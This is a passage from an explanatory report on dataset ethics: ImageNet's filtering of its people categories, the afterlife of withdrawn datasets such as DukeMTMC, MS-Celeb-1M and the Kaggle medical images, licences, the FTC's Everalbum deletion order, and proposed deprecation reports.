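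Using a single flag makes the decision easy but doesn't record the reason for it. "Orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" were both marked sensitive, and the paper's appendix puts them in the same list as the slurs, under the heading "Offensive synsets". A later reviewer checking whether a word's standing had changed could not tell from that list whether the students had considered it an insult in 2019 or only risky to guess from a photograph. The appendix also gives only WordNet's identification numbers, to avoid printing the slurs, so readers have to look up each word.

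Yang and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed or how many of them judged each synset. This is a serious gap, because judgements of offensiveness can vary with the rater's gender and race. Twelve students at one university may not recognise an insult used mainly in another country or against a group none of them belongs to. The students were told to err on the side of caution, but that would not have caught offensive words they took to be harmless.

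### The second filter: what people can picture

The 1,239 remaining synsets included "philanthropist", "demographer" and "policyholder", which are inoffensive but can't be identified from a photograph. To find such synsets, Yang and colleagues used imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each synset with its definition and rated it from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The instructions gave "ballet dancer" as a very easy example and "liar" as a very hard one.

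This time the researchers checked the annotators. They mixed in 20 synsets with known answers, ten of which should get a 5 (such as "nurse") and ten a 1 (such as "agnostic"). For each worker they calculated

Error = √( sum of (rating − correct answer)² ÷ number of check questions answered )

and discarded all the ratings of anyone whose error was 2.0 or more. A worker who clicked 3 every time would be wrong by 2 on every check question and would score exactly 2.0, so the rule excluded people who stayed in the middle of the scale. It would also exclude most of those who clicked at random.

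The number of ratings per synset depended on how closely the workers agreed. After at least four ratings, a program compared the latest three with the earlier ones. If all three fell within one standard deviation of the earlier average, it stopped and used the average of all the ratings as the final score. Otherwise it collected more. Four identical ratings were therefore enough for a final score. Synsets received 8.8 ratings on average.

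Half of the synsets scored 2.60 or less. After looking through the results, Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 4. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, but "bookworm" (3.77) did not. They said other researchers could choose a different cut-off.

| | Categories of people | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Flagged as offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
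| Flagged as hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

The broad definition of "unsafe" made little difference to the final dataset because of the second filter. In their September announcement, Yang and colleagues reported imageability scores for 2,394 synsets, all but the 438 offensive ones, and 219 of these scored above 4. In the paper, they counted only the safe synsets and found 158 with a score of 4 or more. If the scores did not change in between, only about 60 of the 1,155 sensitive categories were easy to picture. The other 1,100 or so would have failed the second filter even if the students had labeled them safe.

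### Daughters, cotters and a test with a classifier

When workers rated how easily they could picture each word, "daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" scored 4.6. A photograph cannot show that someone is a daughter or a sister, only that the person appears to be female. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers who had a daughter or a sister thought of her. A dataset builder needs to know whether a stranger could recognise the category in a picture, but the researchers kept the psychological measure because it had an established procedure.

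The opposite error happened with rare words, which scored low because workers who didn't know them couldn't picture them. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues did not mind losing such categories, since workers are also more likely to mislabel photographs when they don't know the word.

To test whether a model recognises more imageable synsets more accurately, the researchers trained an image classifier on 143 of the safe synsets. None of these synsets contained another, and each had at least 1,000 images. The researchers used 700 images per synset for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. The classifier was right 63.8 per cent of the time on synsets that scored 4 or higher for imageability and 53.0 per cent on the others. The correlation between imageability score and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounted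 for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

Individual categories show why imageability is so weakly linked to classifier accuracy. "Bridegroom" had a perfect imageability score, but the classifier got only 40 per cent right, mainly because WordNet has a second, nearly identical synset for bridegrooms. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored 2.5 for imageability because nobody has seen one, yet the classifier reached 89 per cent. Many of the category's pictures showed ancient artefacts, which have distinctive colours and shapes, and some had no person in them.

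Good test results can't justify keeping a label for people, although developers usually take high accuracy as a sign that a category is sound. In this experiment, the classifier was right 53 per cent of the time on the hard-to-picture categories, compared with less than 1 per cent for random guessing, so it had found plenty of regularities in them. For a category like "ancient", those regularities had little to do with the label's meaning. A bad label may therefore never lower performance.

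### The March 2021 release, and 28 missing categories

Yang and colleagues said in October 2019 that they would release a first set of updates by the end of that year. The filtered dataset was announced on 11 March 2021. Their paper had proposed deleting the unsafe categories and marking the hard-to-picture ones so that people could avoid them. The team instead deleted both groups, so users of the official version can no longer choose their own cut-off for which categories are too hard to picture.

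ImageNet (2021) gave the number of synsets filtered out as 2,702, which would leave 130 of the 2,832 people synsets, but the files support a count of 158. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, distributes a copy of the release with 19,167 classes, 2,674 fewer than the old version's 21,841. The two groups in the paper, of 1,593 and 1,081 synsets, also add up to 2,674, and removing that many from 2,832 leaves 158. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, also count 158 people categories in the new version.

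The image counts also agree. By Luccioni and Crawford's figures, ImageNet shrank from 14,197,087 images to 13,153,500, a loss of 1,043,587. The two groups in the paper held 600,040 and 443,547 images, which add up to the same number. The team evidently removed the categories listed in the paper and no others. The announcement gives no explanation for its figure of 2,702, which is most likely a mistake.

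A discrepancy of 28 categories doesn't affect anyone's results, but resolving it required counting the files. A list of changes published with the release would have made the count unnecessary.

### What the filters could not reach

Deleting a category removed only the copies of photographs filed under it, and many photographs in ImageNet had more than one label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from deleted categories still in the new release under another label. Some were under a harmless label, such as "singer" instead of "songstress", but others were under "G-string" instead of "cover girl", or "bosom" instead of "lover". The team had reviewed only WordNet's branch for people, so it had not considered whether categories of clothing or body parts were suitable for pictures of people.

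Luccioni and Crawford also object to the images that remain in the 158 categories. The "Model" category consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people photographed asleep on trains and in parks, apparently without their knowledge. Luccioni and Crawford question how such a dataset can be called safe, and for whom.

Crawford is assessing the response to her own earlier criticism, and she and Luccioni describe the students as having judged images, when they judged words. The criticism also implies a broader meaning of "safe" than Yang and colleagues gave it. They had stated that it meant only that the label itself was inoffensive, not that inferring it from a picture was possible, useful or ethical. None of the surviving names that Luccioni and Crawford criticise is a slur, which suggests that the first filter did its limited job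 fairly well. Their examples do show that checking the names is not enough to judge the photographs filed under them.

The second filter performed worse than the first. It kept "friend", "stranger" and "acquaintance", although each describes a relationship to somebody outside the picture. These are the same kind of mistake as "daughter", so the odd results that Yang and colleagues noticed were not isolated. The category "president" has a different fault. All the presidents in it are former presidents of the United States, such as George W. Bush, so the label was right when the pictures were taken, but they now belong in another existing category, "ex-president".

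### The challenge set and the blurred faces

The March 2021 release changed nothing for most users, because the team left the 1,000 challenge categories as they were. The three categories for people had passed both filters. But people also appear in challenge photographs labeled for other things, such as chairs, dogs and beer. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, set out to find and blur their faces.

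Researchers ran Amazon's face detector over all 1,431,093 images and then had workers correct the boxes it drew. The detector mistook animals for people, and such software is known to be less reliable for some racial groups, so relying on it alone would have protected those groups' privacy less. In ten mammal categories and ten crowded ones, chosen because the detector was likely to do badly on them, workers reduced the average number of false faces per 50 images from 5.5 to 1.25 and the number of missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95. After correction, the boxes marked 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17 per cent of the set.

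The researchers then trained 15 types of model on the original images and on the blurred ones, three times each. With blurring, the share of images for which a model's first guess was correct fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. The share for which the correct label was among its five best guesses fell by 0.4 points. Covering faces with a grey box lowered these shares slightly more, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Models trained on blurred images did about as well as the others when the researchers adapted them to four further tasks, including detecting people.

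Blurring faces reduced accuracy mainly for objects that people hold or wear near the face. Top-five accuracy dropped by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Top-one accuracy also fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs, even though their pictures contain hardly any human faces, but it rose by 16.9 points for Siberian huskies. The two breeds look so alike that the models' predictions between them were almost arbitrary, and blurring happened to shift those predictions toward huskies.

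Blurring faces could therefore protect some privacy with little effect on model accuracy, though people may still recognise someone by height or clothing. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* (2021) reported that the team planned to replace the unblurred version of the challenge set with the blurred one. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found both versions on the website.

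VentureBeat also reported that Birhane and Prabhu, who audited Tiny Images, complained that the ImageNet team had used critics' ideas without crediting them. The later version of the blurring paper cites their audit and notes that they had suggested blurring faces.

### Safe for how long?

Yang and colleagues called the 1,239 synsets that passed the first filter "temporarily" safe. They expected views of what is offensive to keep changing, so they were updating the website to let users report more synsets. This would have been a sensible way to keep the list current, since with 158 synsets left, a few people could review every report by hand.

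There is no sign that the reporting function exists. When the team redesigned the website in March 2021, it cut "tangential or outdated functions" to concentrate on downloads. In June 2026 ImageNet's *Download* page offered the data and the terms of access but no way to report a category. In August 2026 the project page of Yang and colleagues had only the paper's abstract and links. Neither page had the promised tool for rebalancing the pictures of people by gender, skin colour or age. The reporting form may have existed for a while, but it led to no later official version of the full dataset that Luccioni and Crawford could find.

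The official list is therefore still based on the judgments of twelve students in about 2019. Most of the deleted insults, like those in Tiny Images, were probably unacceptable long before then. The published procedure has no step for detecting whether one of the 158 remaining names becomes an insult in the next decade.

### The old list is still in use

Anyone who wants the 2,832 original categories can probably still get them. In May 2026, Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, still listed Deng, Dong and colleagues' *Imagenet Full (Fall 2011 release)*, at 1.31 terabytes. It also lists the filtered version, *ImageNet21K (Winter 2021 Release)*, at 1.19 terabytes. A listed file may have nobody sharing it at a given moment, but Luccioni and Crawford's survey shows that developers had no trouble obtaining the old data.

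A survey of 65 models trained on the full ImageNet in timm, a popular library of ready-made image models, found only one that had used the filtered release. Another 24 had used the 2011 version, and 38 had used in-house copies made by Google or Microsoft that kept the old categories, so 62 of the 65 were trained with the complete old list. Many of these predate the filtered release, but of the 20 models dated 2022 or 2023, when it was already available, 19 used the old list.

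The remaining two models used an edition that leaves out categories with few pictures. It has 11,221 categories, while Hugging Face's *imagenet w21 p*, made from the filtered release by the same rules, has 10,450, so the older edition probably contains about 770 of the deleted categories for people.

The survey shows that developers were still training and publishing new models on the categories two years after the team had removed them from the official download. The team had published the identification numbers of the unsafe synsets, so anyone with an old copy could have deleted those folders without downloading the dataset again. The survey covers a single library and can't show what companies use privately. A model trained on the old list also won't necessarily label anyone a kleptomaniac, because developers often adapt such models to other tasks with other labels.

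## What happens to copies, derived datasets and trained models

Developers could keep training on ImageNet's deleted categories because the creators had no control over files people had already downloaded. The same problem arises when creators withdraw a whole dataset. Other people may have put copies on file-sharing sites, released cropped, cleaned or relabelled versions as derived datasets, or published models trained on the data. Many users also have private copies, like the in-house copies of ImageNet at Google and Microsoft, and outsiders can rarely count them.

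Peng and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of what happens after a dataset is withdrawn, examining 946 papers to see how researchers used three datasets of faces and people.

### How the study found its papers

Peng and colleagues chose DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M from a list of 54 datasets because these were the most cited ones that their creators had retracted. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a heavily cited collection of faces from news photographs, because it dates from 2007 and they could follow it for longer. Its creators had not withdrawn it.

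Searching only for papers that cite the original datasets would have missed many users. The researchers therefore also looked for "derivatives", meaning datasets and trained models that other people had made from the data. They found these by reading the passages around keywords in the citing papers they could download. They then collected the papers that cited the original datasets or any derivative with at least 100 citations. By December 2020 they had 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for LFW.

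They drew a random sample from each group, spread across years of publication, of 20 per cent or 400 papers, whichever was smaller. The samples contained 275, 276 and 400 papers, or 946 in total after removing duplicates. Peng read them all and recorded whether each one used the data, and which version. Sometimes Peng had to infer this from details in the paper. One paper named and cited DukeMTMC, but described it as a benchmark for a different task and gave image counts that exactly matched those of DukeMTMC-ReID, a derived dataset. Peng concluded that the researchers had probably used the derived dataset.

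The extra searching paid off. Of the 142 sampled papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, 63 cited only the paper that introduced it, so a search for citations of the original would have missed them. (The same figure exposes a slip in the study's summary table, which lists 114 papers using DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 179 using MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. The two numbers must be the wrong way round, because 142 papers used DukeMTMC-ReID alone.)

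### Use in the year after the takedowns

Both datasets went offline in April 2019. In the sampled papers from 2020, Peng and colleagues found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. The samples covered a fifth of the papers, so multiplying by five suggests about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in that one year. The luck of the draw could move the DukeMTMC estimate by roughly

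1.96 × √(73 × 0.8) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 75

in either direction, which gives a range of about 290 to 440. The number of papers would be slightly lower than the number of uses, since a few papers used more than one version.

In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team of Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after the takedown, which they dated to June 2019. At least 116 of these papers used derived datasets. The two results are compatible, because 135 was the number of papers the team had found by then and 365 is an estimate for all the papers in a larger collection. Some of the 135 had passed review at CVPR and AAAI, two of the field's most prestigious conferences.

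The researchers call their counts lower bounds because Semantic Scholar, the index they searched, doesn't list every paper, and they had no systematic way to find every derivative. They also searched a little too early to find all the papers from 2020. Their first collection had 3 per cent fewer DukeMTMC papers from that year, and 8 per cent fewer MS-Celeb-1M papers, than the one they rebuilt in August 2021.

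Researchers who used the dataset in a 2020 paper didn't necessarily ignore the retraction. They may have finished their experiments before April 2019, or never heard about it. The study also covers only published research. A company can train a face recognition product on MS-Celeb-1M without writing a paper, so the count of 946 papers can't show whether use in industry rose, fell or stopped.

### Which copies survived

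Peng and colleagues reported that MS-Celeb-1M was still available in full through Academic Torrents and Archive.org. Five derived datasets containing its images were also available, one of them by email request, as were 20 collections of trained models on GitHub.

For DukeMTMC, they found no copy of the original videos. The file-sharing copies that *Automating Ambiguity* mentions may have surfaced later, or may have been derived datasets. Two derived datasets containing its images, DukeMTMC-ReID and DukeMTMC-VideoReID, were still free to download. A third, Occluded-DukeMTMC, was no longer available, but its creators' script for generating it from DukeMTMC-ReID was still online, so anyone could rebuild it in a few minutes.

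The copies that survive are the ones people mostly use. Only one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC in 2020 involved the original dataset, while 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID. Of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M, 11 involved the original, 17 involved derived datasets and 26 involved trained models. Erasing every copy of Duke's original videos would have prevented only one of the 73 uses, but removing DukeMTMC-ReID from its download page would at least have made 63 of them harder.

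### What people made from the data

DukeMTMC-ReID became more popular than DukeMTMC, the dataset it was made from, because it suited a different task. Its creators cut out pictures of each person using the boxes already drawn around people in the Duke videos. Developers use these pictures to train software for "re-identification", which means recognising the same person in images from different cameras. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a program could do all of the cutting, so making the new dataset took far less work than filming and labelling people from scratch.

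The researchers found 41 derivatives of the three datasets and sorted them by what their makers had done.

| What the makers did | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Made the data suitable for a new application | 21 | Masks drawn onto LFW faces, to train software that recognises masked people |
| Trained and released models | 6 types of model | Face recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M |
| Added labels describing people | 7 | Gender, race or ethnicity, "attractiveness" |
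| Removed errors from the original | 5 | Cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M |
| Aligned or cropped the faces, or turned them to the front | 5 | Versions of LFW |

The numbers add up to more than 41 because some derivatives belong in two rows.

A derived dataset can have faults that its parent lacked. LFW labels each face with a name, which can be checked. People later added "attractiveness" labels, which are social judgements, to the same photographs. LFW's creators could not prevent this because they had released the dataset without a licence. Cleaning may also change a dataset unintentionally. A program that discards photographs that are hard to match may discard more photographs of one group than of another. Peng and colleagues raised this as a question but did not measure it.

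### Cutting off access and changing norms

A retraction can reduce use of a dataset by making the data hard to get, or by persuading researchers, reviewers and publishers that nobody should use it even when copies are easy to find. Peng and colleagues conclude that the retractions of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M did neither effectively.

The study's counts suggest that removal had some effect on access to the originals. The original DukeMTMC accounted for 13 of 112 uses in the sample (12 per cent) before 2020 and one of 73 in 2020. The original MS-Celeb-1M fell from 30 of 59 uses (about half) to 11 of 54 (a fifth). Researchers may have been moving to the derived versions anyway because these were more convenient, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the takedowns. But some people did have trouble finding the originals. The study quotes five Reddit posts from people looking for one of the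 two datasets, including a student who was stuck on a thesis because every paper on the topic used DukeMTMC.

That student's problem also shows why norms are slow to change. A researcher who refuses to use the old dataset gives up the comparison with earlier results, and a reviewer may ask why that comparison is missing.

Two of the five Reddit posts mentioned or linked to reports about privacy, but their writers still wanted the data. Evidently, people can know that a dataset has been criticised without believing that they shouldn't use it. However, neither Duke nor Microsoft had asked anyone to stop using the data. The study shows that silent or vague retractions did little to change norms, but it can't show what a clear request would have done. The creators of Tiny Images made such a request, but Peng and colleagues did not count later uses of that dataset.

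### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The best-known datasets derived from Tiny Images are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made at the University of Toronto in 2009. Each contains 60,000 pictures from Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 sorts them into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, including "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". The team did not trust the labels that came with the pictures, so they used the search nouns only to find candidates and paid students to look at each one and reject those that didn't match the class.

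Whether the CIFAR datasets inherited a fault from Tiny Images depends on the fault. The slurs were labels, which the CIFAR team replaced, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 can output "frog" or "truck" but not a slur. Explicit pictures are unlikely to have survived in a class such as "truck", because a student had to approve each picture. They could more easily have survived in "woman", because an explicit photograph of a woman still fits that label.

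Checking the labels did not address consent. CIFAR-100 has 3,000 pictures in its five classes for people. Krizhevsky and colleagues took them from the same web searches as the rest of Tiny Images, and nobody asked the people in them for consent. CIFAR-10 has far less of this problem, though a driver or rider may appear in some of its pictures.

Some of the old labels also survive in the picture file names stored in the downloadable files. Each name is made from the noun under which the search engine returned the picture, so one frog in CIFAR-10 still carries the scientific name of its species. The team collected candidates under each class name and under the narrower nouns that WordNet lists below it. WordNet lists several insults below "woman", so a picture that CIFAR-100 labels "woman" may have a slur in its file name. Models don't normally see these names during training, and anyone with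 a copy could list them in a few minutes to see whether any need removing.

A derived dataset thus inherits a fault if it keeps the faulty part of the original. New labels can fix bad labels but not missing consent. Cropping the Duke videos to make DukeMTMC-ReID did not fix their fault, which was filming people outdoors and publishing the result, because the cropped pictures show the same people. By this test, the case for giving up DukeMTMC-ReID is much stronger than for CIFAR-10, and the classes for people in CIFAR-100 fall somewhere between.

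Researchers don't seem to be making such distinctions, at least in routine paperwork. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, includes a checklist that asks about safeguards for risky releases, such as datasets scraped from the internet. The answer given is that the question doesn't apply, partly because the experiments use CIFAR-10, "a standard public benchmark dataset". That may well be the right answer for a paper that releases no images, but it treats being standard as reassurance, even though a standard dataset can be derived from a withdrawn one.

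### Children's faces labelled "autistic"

More recent counts come mainly from medical research. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites about autism, labelled half of them autistic and half not, and uploaded them to Kaggle. No one had confirmed the diagnoses, and the families had probably not agreed to this use. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive and posted the link in comments on Kaggle, and two other Kaggle users uploaded what appeared to be copies.

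Smut Clyde's scathing blog post on papers that use such data, *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (2026), reports that copies also turned up on Mendeley, a site for sharing research data. One Kaggle user added more faces and released a version with 3,374 images. Anyone who knew to avoid Piosenka's dataset by name could still have used this version without recognising it.

In late 2025, The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. That count includes papers from before the removal in May 2022, and citing a dataset doesn't always mean training on it. The copies were still on Kaggle more than three years after the company removed the original. They disappeared after the reporters asked Google, which owns Kaggle, about them.

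The publisher Springer Nature then searched its publications for any version of the dataset and decided to retract 38 of them, removing the text of all but one. No conference had done this for DukeMTMC. Medical Brief reports that nearly all of those retractions were later completed, and that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, another large publisher, attached warnings to 25 articles. This approach works even when copies are easy to download, because researchers have little reason to use data that will get a paper retracted. However, it came late and covered only papers that somebody had identified.

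### Why copyright worked for the stroke images

How a platform responds to a complaint about a dataset can depend heavily on the type of complaint. One dataset on Kaggle contained 1,024 images of supposed stroke patients, and its uploader described it as educational. Retraction Watch reports that Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, told Kaggle the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it up.

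Barnett then used a reverse image search to match four of the images to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several appeared to show a girl whose photographs had been published there with permission, for other clinicians to see. The association does not allow anyone to reuse such pictures without written permission. Barnett alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle. The faults in the other thousand images had not led to the dataset's removal, but after the journal's complaint the whole dataset was gone by July 2026.

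Kaggle has not explained the difference, but its statements and the law suggest an answer. Its rules forbid copyright infringement but don't require data to be accurate. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that Barnett and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson questioned two other datasets of supposed patient records for stroke and diabetes. Kaggle replied that these did not break its terms and that it relied on users to describe where data came from. A representative also told Gibson that it was "unclear what response you are looking for".

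A copyright complaint is easier for a website to handle than a complaint about mislabelled data, because the owner points to particular pictures and the website doesn't have to judge any science. Under US law, a website that hosts other people's uploads may also become liable for infringement if it ignores a valid notice. It faces no comparable general penalty for hosting a photograph of Bell's palsy labelled "stroke".

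Barnett said he would use copyright again, but it only works when an owner is willing to complain. No photographer or journal owns the contents of an invented table of patients, so entirely fabricated data may be the hardest to remove this way. A copyright complaint can also take down an accurate dataset.

The removed dataset's page now returns an error, and Kaggle sends its reasons for a removal only to the person who uploaded the files. The company did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how users find out about removals.

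The journals had to deal with the papers separately. On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper that had trained a stroke detector on the images. According to the retraction notice, nobody could confirm the diagnoses, and the dataset "can no longer be verified through its original source". Another image dataset that the paper used was already gone from Kaggle. Deletion protects the people in the pictures, but it can also prevent others from checking what a model learned from them. Crawford and Paglen made the same complaint about vanished datasets generally. Keeping a restricted copy for auditors would protect those people and still allow the checks.

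At least two further papers published in 2026 used the stroke images.

### Counting the models

Faulty data can spread to many models. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, found 125 studies that had built prediction models from one of the two tables of patient records, and 86 review articles that cited those models. The stroke table, at least, was still online in July 2026, so these figures don't measure use after withdrawal. The researchers could find no record of when, where, why or how anyone had collected the data, and could not establish that the patients were real.

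There was evidence that three of the models had been used with patients. Another 11 had been turned into phone or computer tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* was published. People who use such a calculator never see the dataset, and removing it from Kaggle would not change the results they get.

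By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles based on the tables, according to the investigators' university, QUT (2026). In early July, a new preprint justified using the stroke table by calling it "widely adopted", with more than 100 published uses. Retraction Watch traced that number to Barnett's work warning people against the data. Another researcher, challenged earlier about the same problem, had replied with a list of 25 other articles that used the dataset. Where researchers take popularity as a sign of quality, each published use makes the next one easier to defend, even when the uses were counted as part of a warning.

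### Licences and what they cover

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't necessarily end the licence on existing copies. Duke's researchers released DukeMTMC under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence that lets people share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes. A researcher who downloaded the videos in 2018 and follows the licence's terms doesn't breach it by using them today. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, a study of 311 GitHub projects, is therefore too broad in treating any continued use of a withdrawn dataset as a licence violation. The objection to using the videos rests on the rights of the people filmed, which a copyright licence doesn't settle.

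Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M was stricter. It limited users to non-commercial research and prohibited them from distributing the dataset or anything derived from it, so the public copies broke its terms from the start. The licence had little practical effect. Peng and colleagues found that only four of the seven derived datasets they checked passed on the non-commercial restriction. Only three of the 21 GitHub repositories they found with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M did so.

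Their main table lists the other 18 repositories as released "under commercial licenses", but the detailed list shows that only nine had standard licences that allow commercial use. The remaining nine had no licence at all. Publishing without a licence usually leaves the owner's rights in place, so the owners of those nine had not given anyone permission to sell the models. A company might still have used them, because it is easy to mistake a missing licence for permission.

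Lawyers also disagree about whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. Using search engines, Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions of this question. One person claimed that nearly everybody assumes it doesn't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit that includes models trained on ImageNet, said commercial use might be acceptable but that there was no official answer. The researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal, and 14 discussions can't show how common commercial use is.

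### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can sometimes order a company to delete the models as well as the data. The standard example is the settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC announced the settlement in January 2021 and made it final that May.

According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned it on, but in most places it was on by default. The company also promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used the combined data to develop face recognition software that it sold to other businesses.

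The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos. Developers can't simply remove one person's contribution from a trained model, because each photograph slightly changes many of the model's numbers during training. Deleting the whole model removes that contribution with certainty. It also takes away what the company gained from the data, which the company would have kept if the order had covered only the photographs.

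The FTC could issue the order because Everalbum had misled its own customers, not because it had used faces from public datasets. A company that had trained only on those faces would have made no promise to the people in the datasets, and someone who downloads a withdrawn research dataset is usually in the same position. The FTC's general powers also mostly don't cover non-profit universities or the foreign military academies that used DukeMTMC.

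Everalbum agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them on a company that contested them. The order also applied only to Everalbum and those acting with it. MS-Celeb-1M models, by contrast, were in 21 public repositories run by many people, and anyone who had downloaded one could keep it after the repository closed. Such an order also depends on knowing what a model was trained on. Everalbum had built its own training data and could trace which models came from it, but a business that takes a ready-made model from GitHub may not know whose faces were used to train it.

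## Deprecation reports and a central register

Dataset creators can't recall copies that other people hold, but they can tell those people what is wrong with the data and what to do about it. Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard way to do this. Creators would write a deprecation report, a permanent identifier would lead readers to it, and a central register would let anyone look up a dataset's status.

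### Five failings in six cases

Luccioni and colleagues based their framework on the removals of Tiny Images, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, MegaFace and HRT Transgender, and on ImageNet's deleted categories. Two of the five failings they found concern what the datasets' creators wrote. Creators gave their reasons for removal inconsistently or not at all, and only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data.

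No single creator could have fixed the other three problems. First, copies kept circulating. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft took it down. Second, there was no central directory of deprecated datasets. Papers With Code, a website that indexed machine learning research, marked MS-Celeb-1M as deprecated, and Google Dataset Search picked up the mark, but such sites mainly helped with datasets that critics had already investigated. Third, when one dataset turned out to be faulty, nobody systematically checked others built from the same material. Tencent ML-Images, which draws on ImageNet, stayed in use without such a check.

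### The six parts of a deprecation report

Luccioni and colleagues illustrate the report with an invented dataset called FaceFeels, made up of six million photographs of faces that a research lab collected from the web to train software that detects emotions. Anyone with a university email address could apply to download them. The lab kept the addresses but never asked what people wanted the data for.

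The report begins with the reasons for deprecation. Creators should explain publicly which risks they considered, who faces them and over what period, paying particular attention to groups that have had little power in computing research. The FaceFeels lab cites the way it collected the photographs, doubts about whether software can read emotions from faces, and the harm such software could do. The doubts about emotion detection apply to the labels as well as the photographs, so they also give someone who has only a trained model a reason to distrust it.

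The report then sets out a plan for carrying out the deprecation and limiting the damage. It covers how creators will cut off access, where they will announce the deprecation, how they will discourage further use and which derived datasets people should perhaps stop using too. The FaceFeels lab emails everyone who applied for the data, asks them to stop using it and names one contact for questions. It also asks researchers to add notices to their published papers. The lab has found a copy on another site, so it asks that site's administrators to delete the files within 30 days and leave a note with a link to the report.

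People who depend on the dataset can appeal. FaceFeels users have 30 days from the lab's email to ask for continued use or more time, and the lab promises a decision within 15 days. The fourth part, the timeline, should give people enough time to understand and challenge the decision. The lab will take the files down 30 days after the public announcement.

Under these dates, the lab could remove the files before it has decided every appeal. If it sends its emails on the day of the announcement, someone who appeals on day 30 may not get an answer until day 45, which is 15 days after the files go offline. A 15-day appeal window would let the lab decide every case before the removal.

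The fifth part sets out who may use the data afterwards. The FaceFeels lab keeps a complete copy for researchers who study fairness or audit systems, and refuses access to anyone who wants to train face recognition or emotion detection software. Applicants must explain their research and accept the lab's terms.

The last part, the publication check, depends on leading machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. They could require authors to affirm that their papers use no deprecated dataset, and reject papers that break the rule. A researcher with permission to use FaceFeels would submit the approved terms along with the paper.

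FaceFeels is a fairly easy case because the lab knows who applied for the data. In a second invented example, a car insurer called DataDriver has put driving records on several public sites without closely tracking downloads. It deprecates the records because someone could combine them with other data to identify drivers. The company has to search for copies and write to researchers whose papers used the records. It will let approved researchers query its own copy but not download it, which avoids creating more copies it can't control.

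Neither example names a derived dataset, although listing them is part of the framework. Nearly all the uses of DukeMTMC that Peng and colleagues found in 2020 involved a derived dataset, so a lab that followed the FaceFeels example closely could still miss most of the people using its data.

The reasons for deprecation are the most useful part of the report when a moral label has gone out of date. ImageNet's list of unsafe categories put "orphan" under the same heading as slurs. A deprecation report could explain which labels were insults from the start, which had become insulting and which were only risky to guess from a photograph. The template doesn't include this distinction. Luccioni and colleagues come closest to it when they discuss WordNet's old vocabulary. They suggest that WordNet could at least carry a disclaimer about its origin and how language has changed since or, better,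 that people could keep the current version for historical research and make a newer one for present-day systems.

### Who would run the register

Luccioni and colleagues want creators to file their reports in a public register run by a leading conference such as NeurIPS or a professional body such as the Association for Computing Machinery. Researchers could then check one site before using a dataset. University libraries and ethics boards could help creators complete the reports.

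The register would also accept fault reports from people who did not create the dataset. The MetaFilter users who found slurs in Tiny Images in 2009 had no such channel, though one would have helped only if a user had thought the slurs worth reporting.

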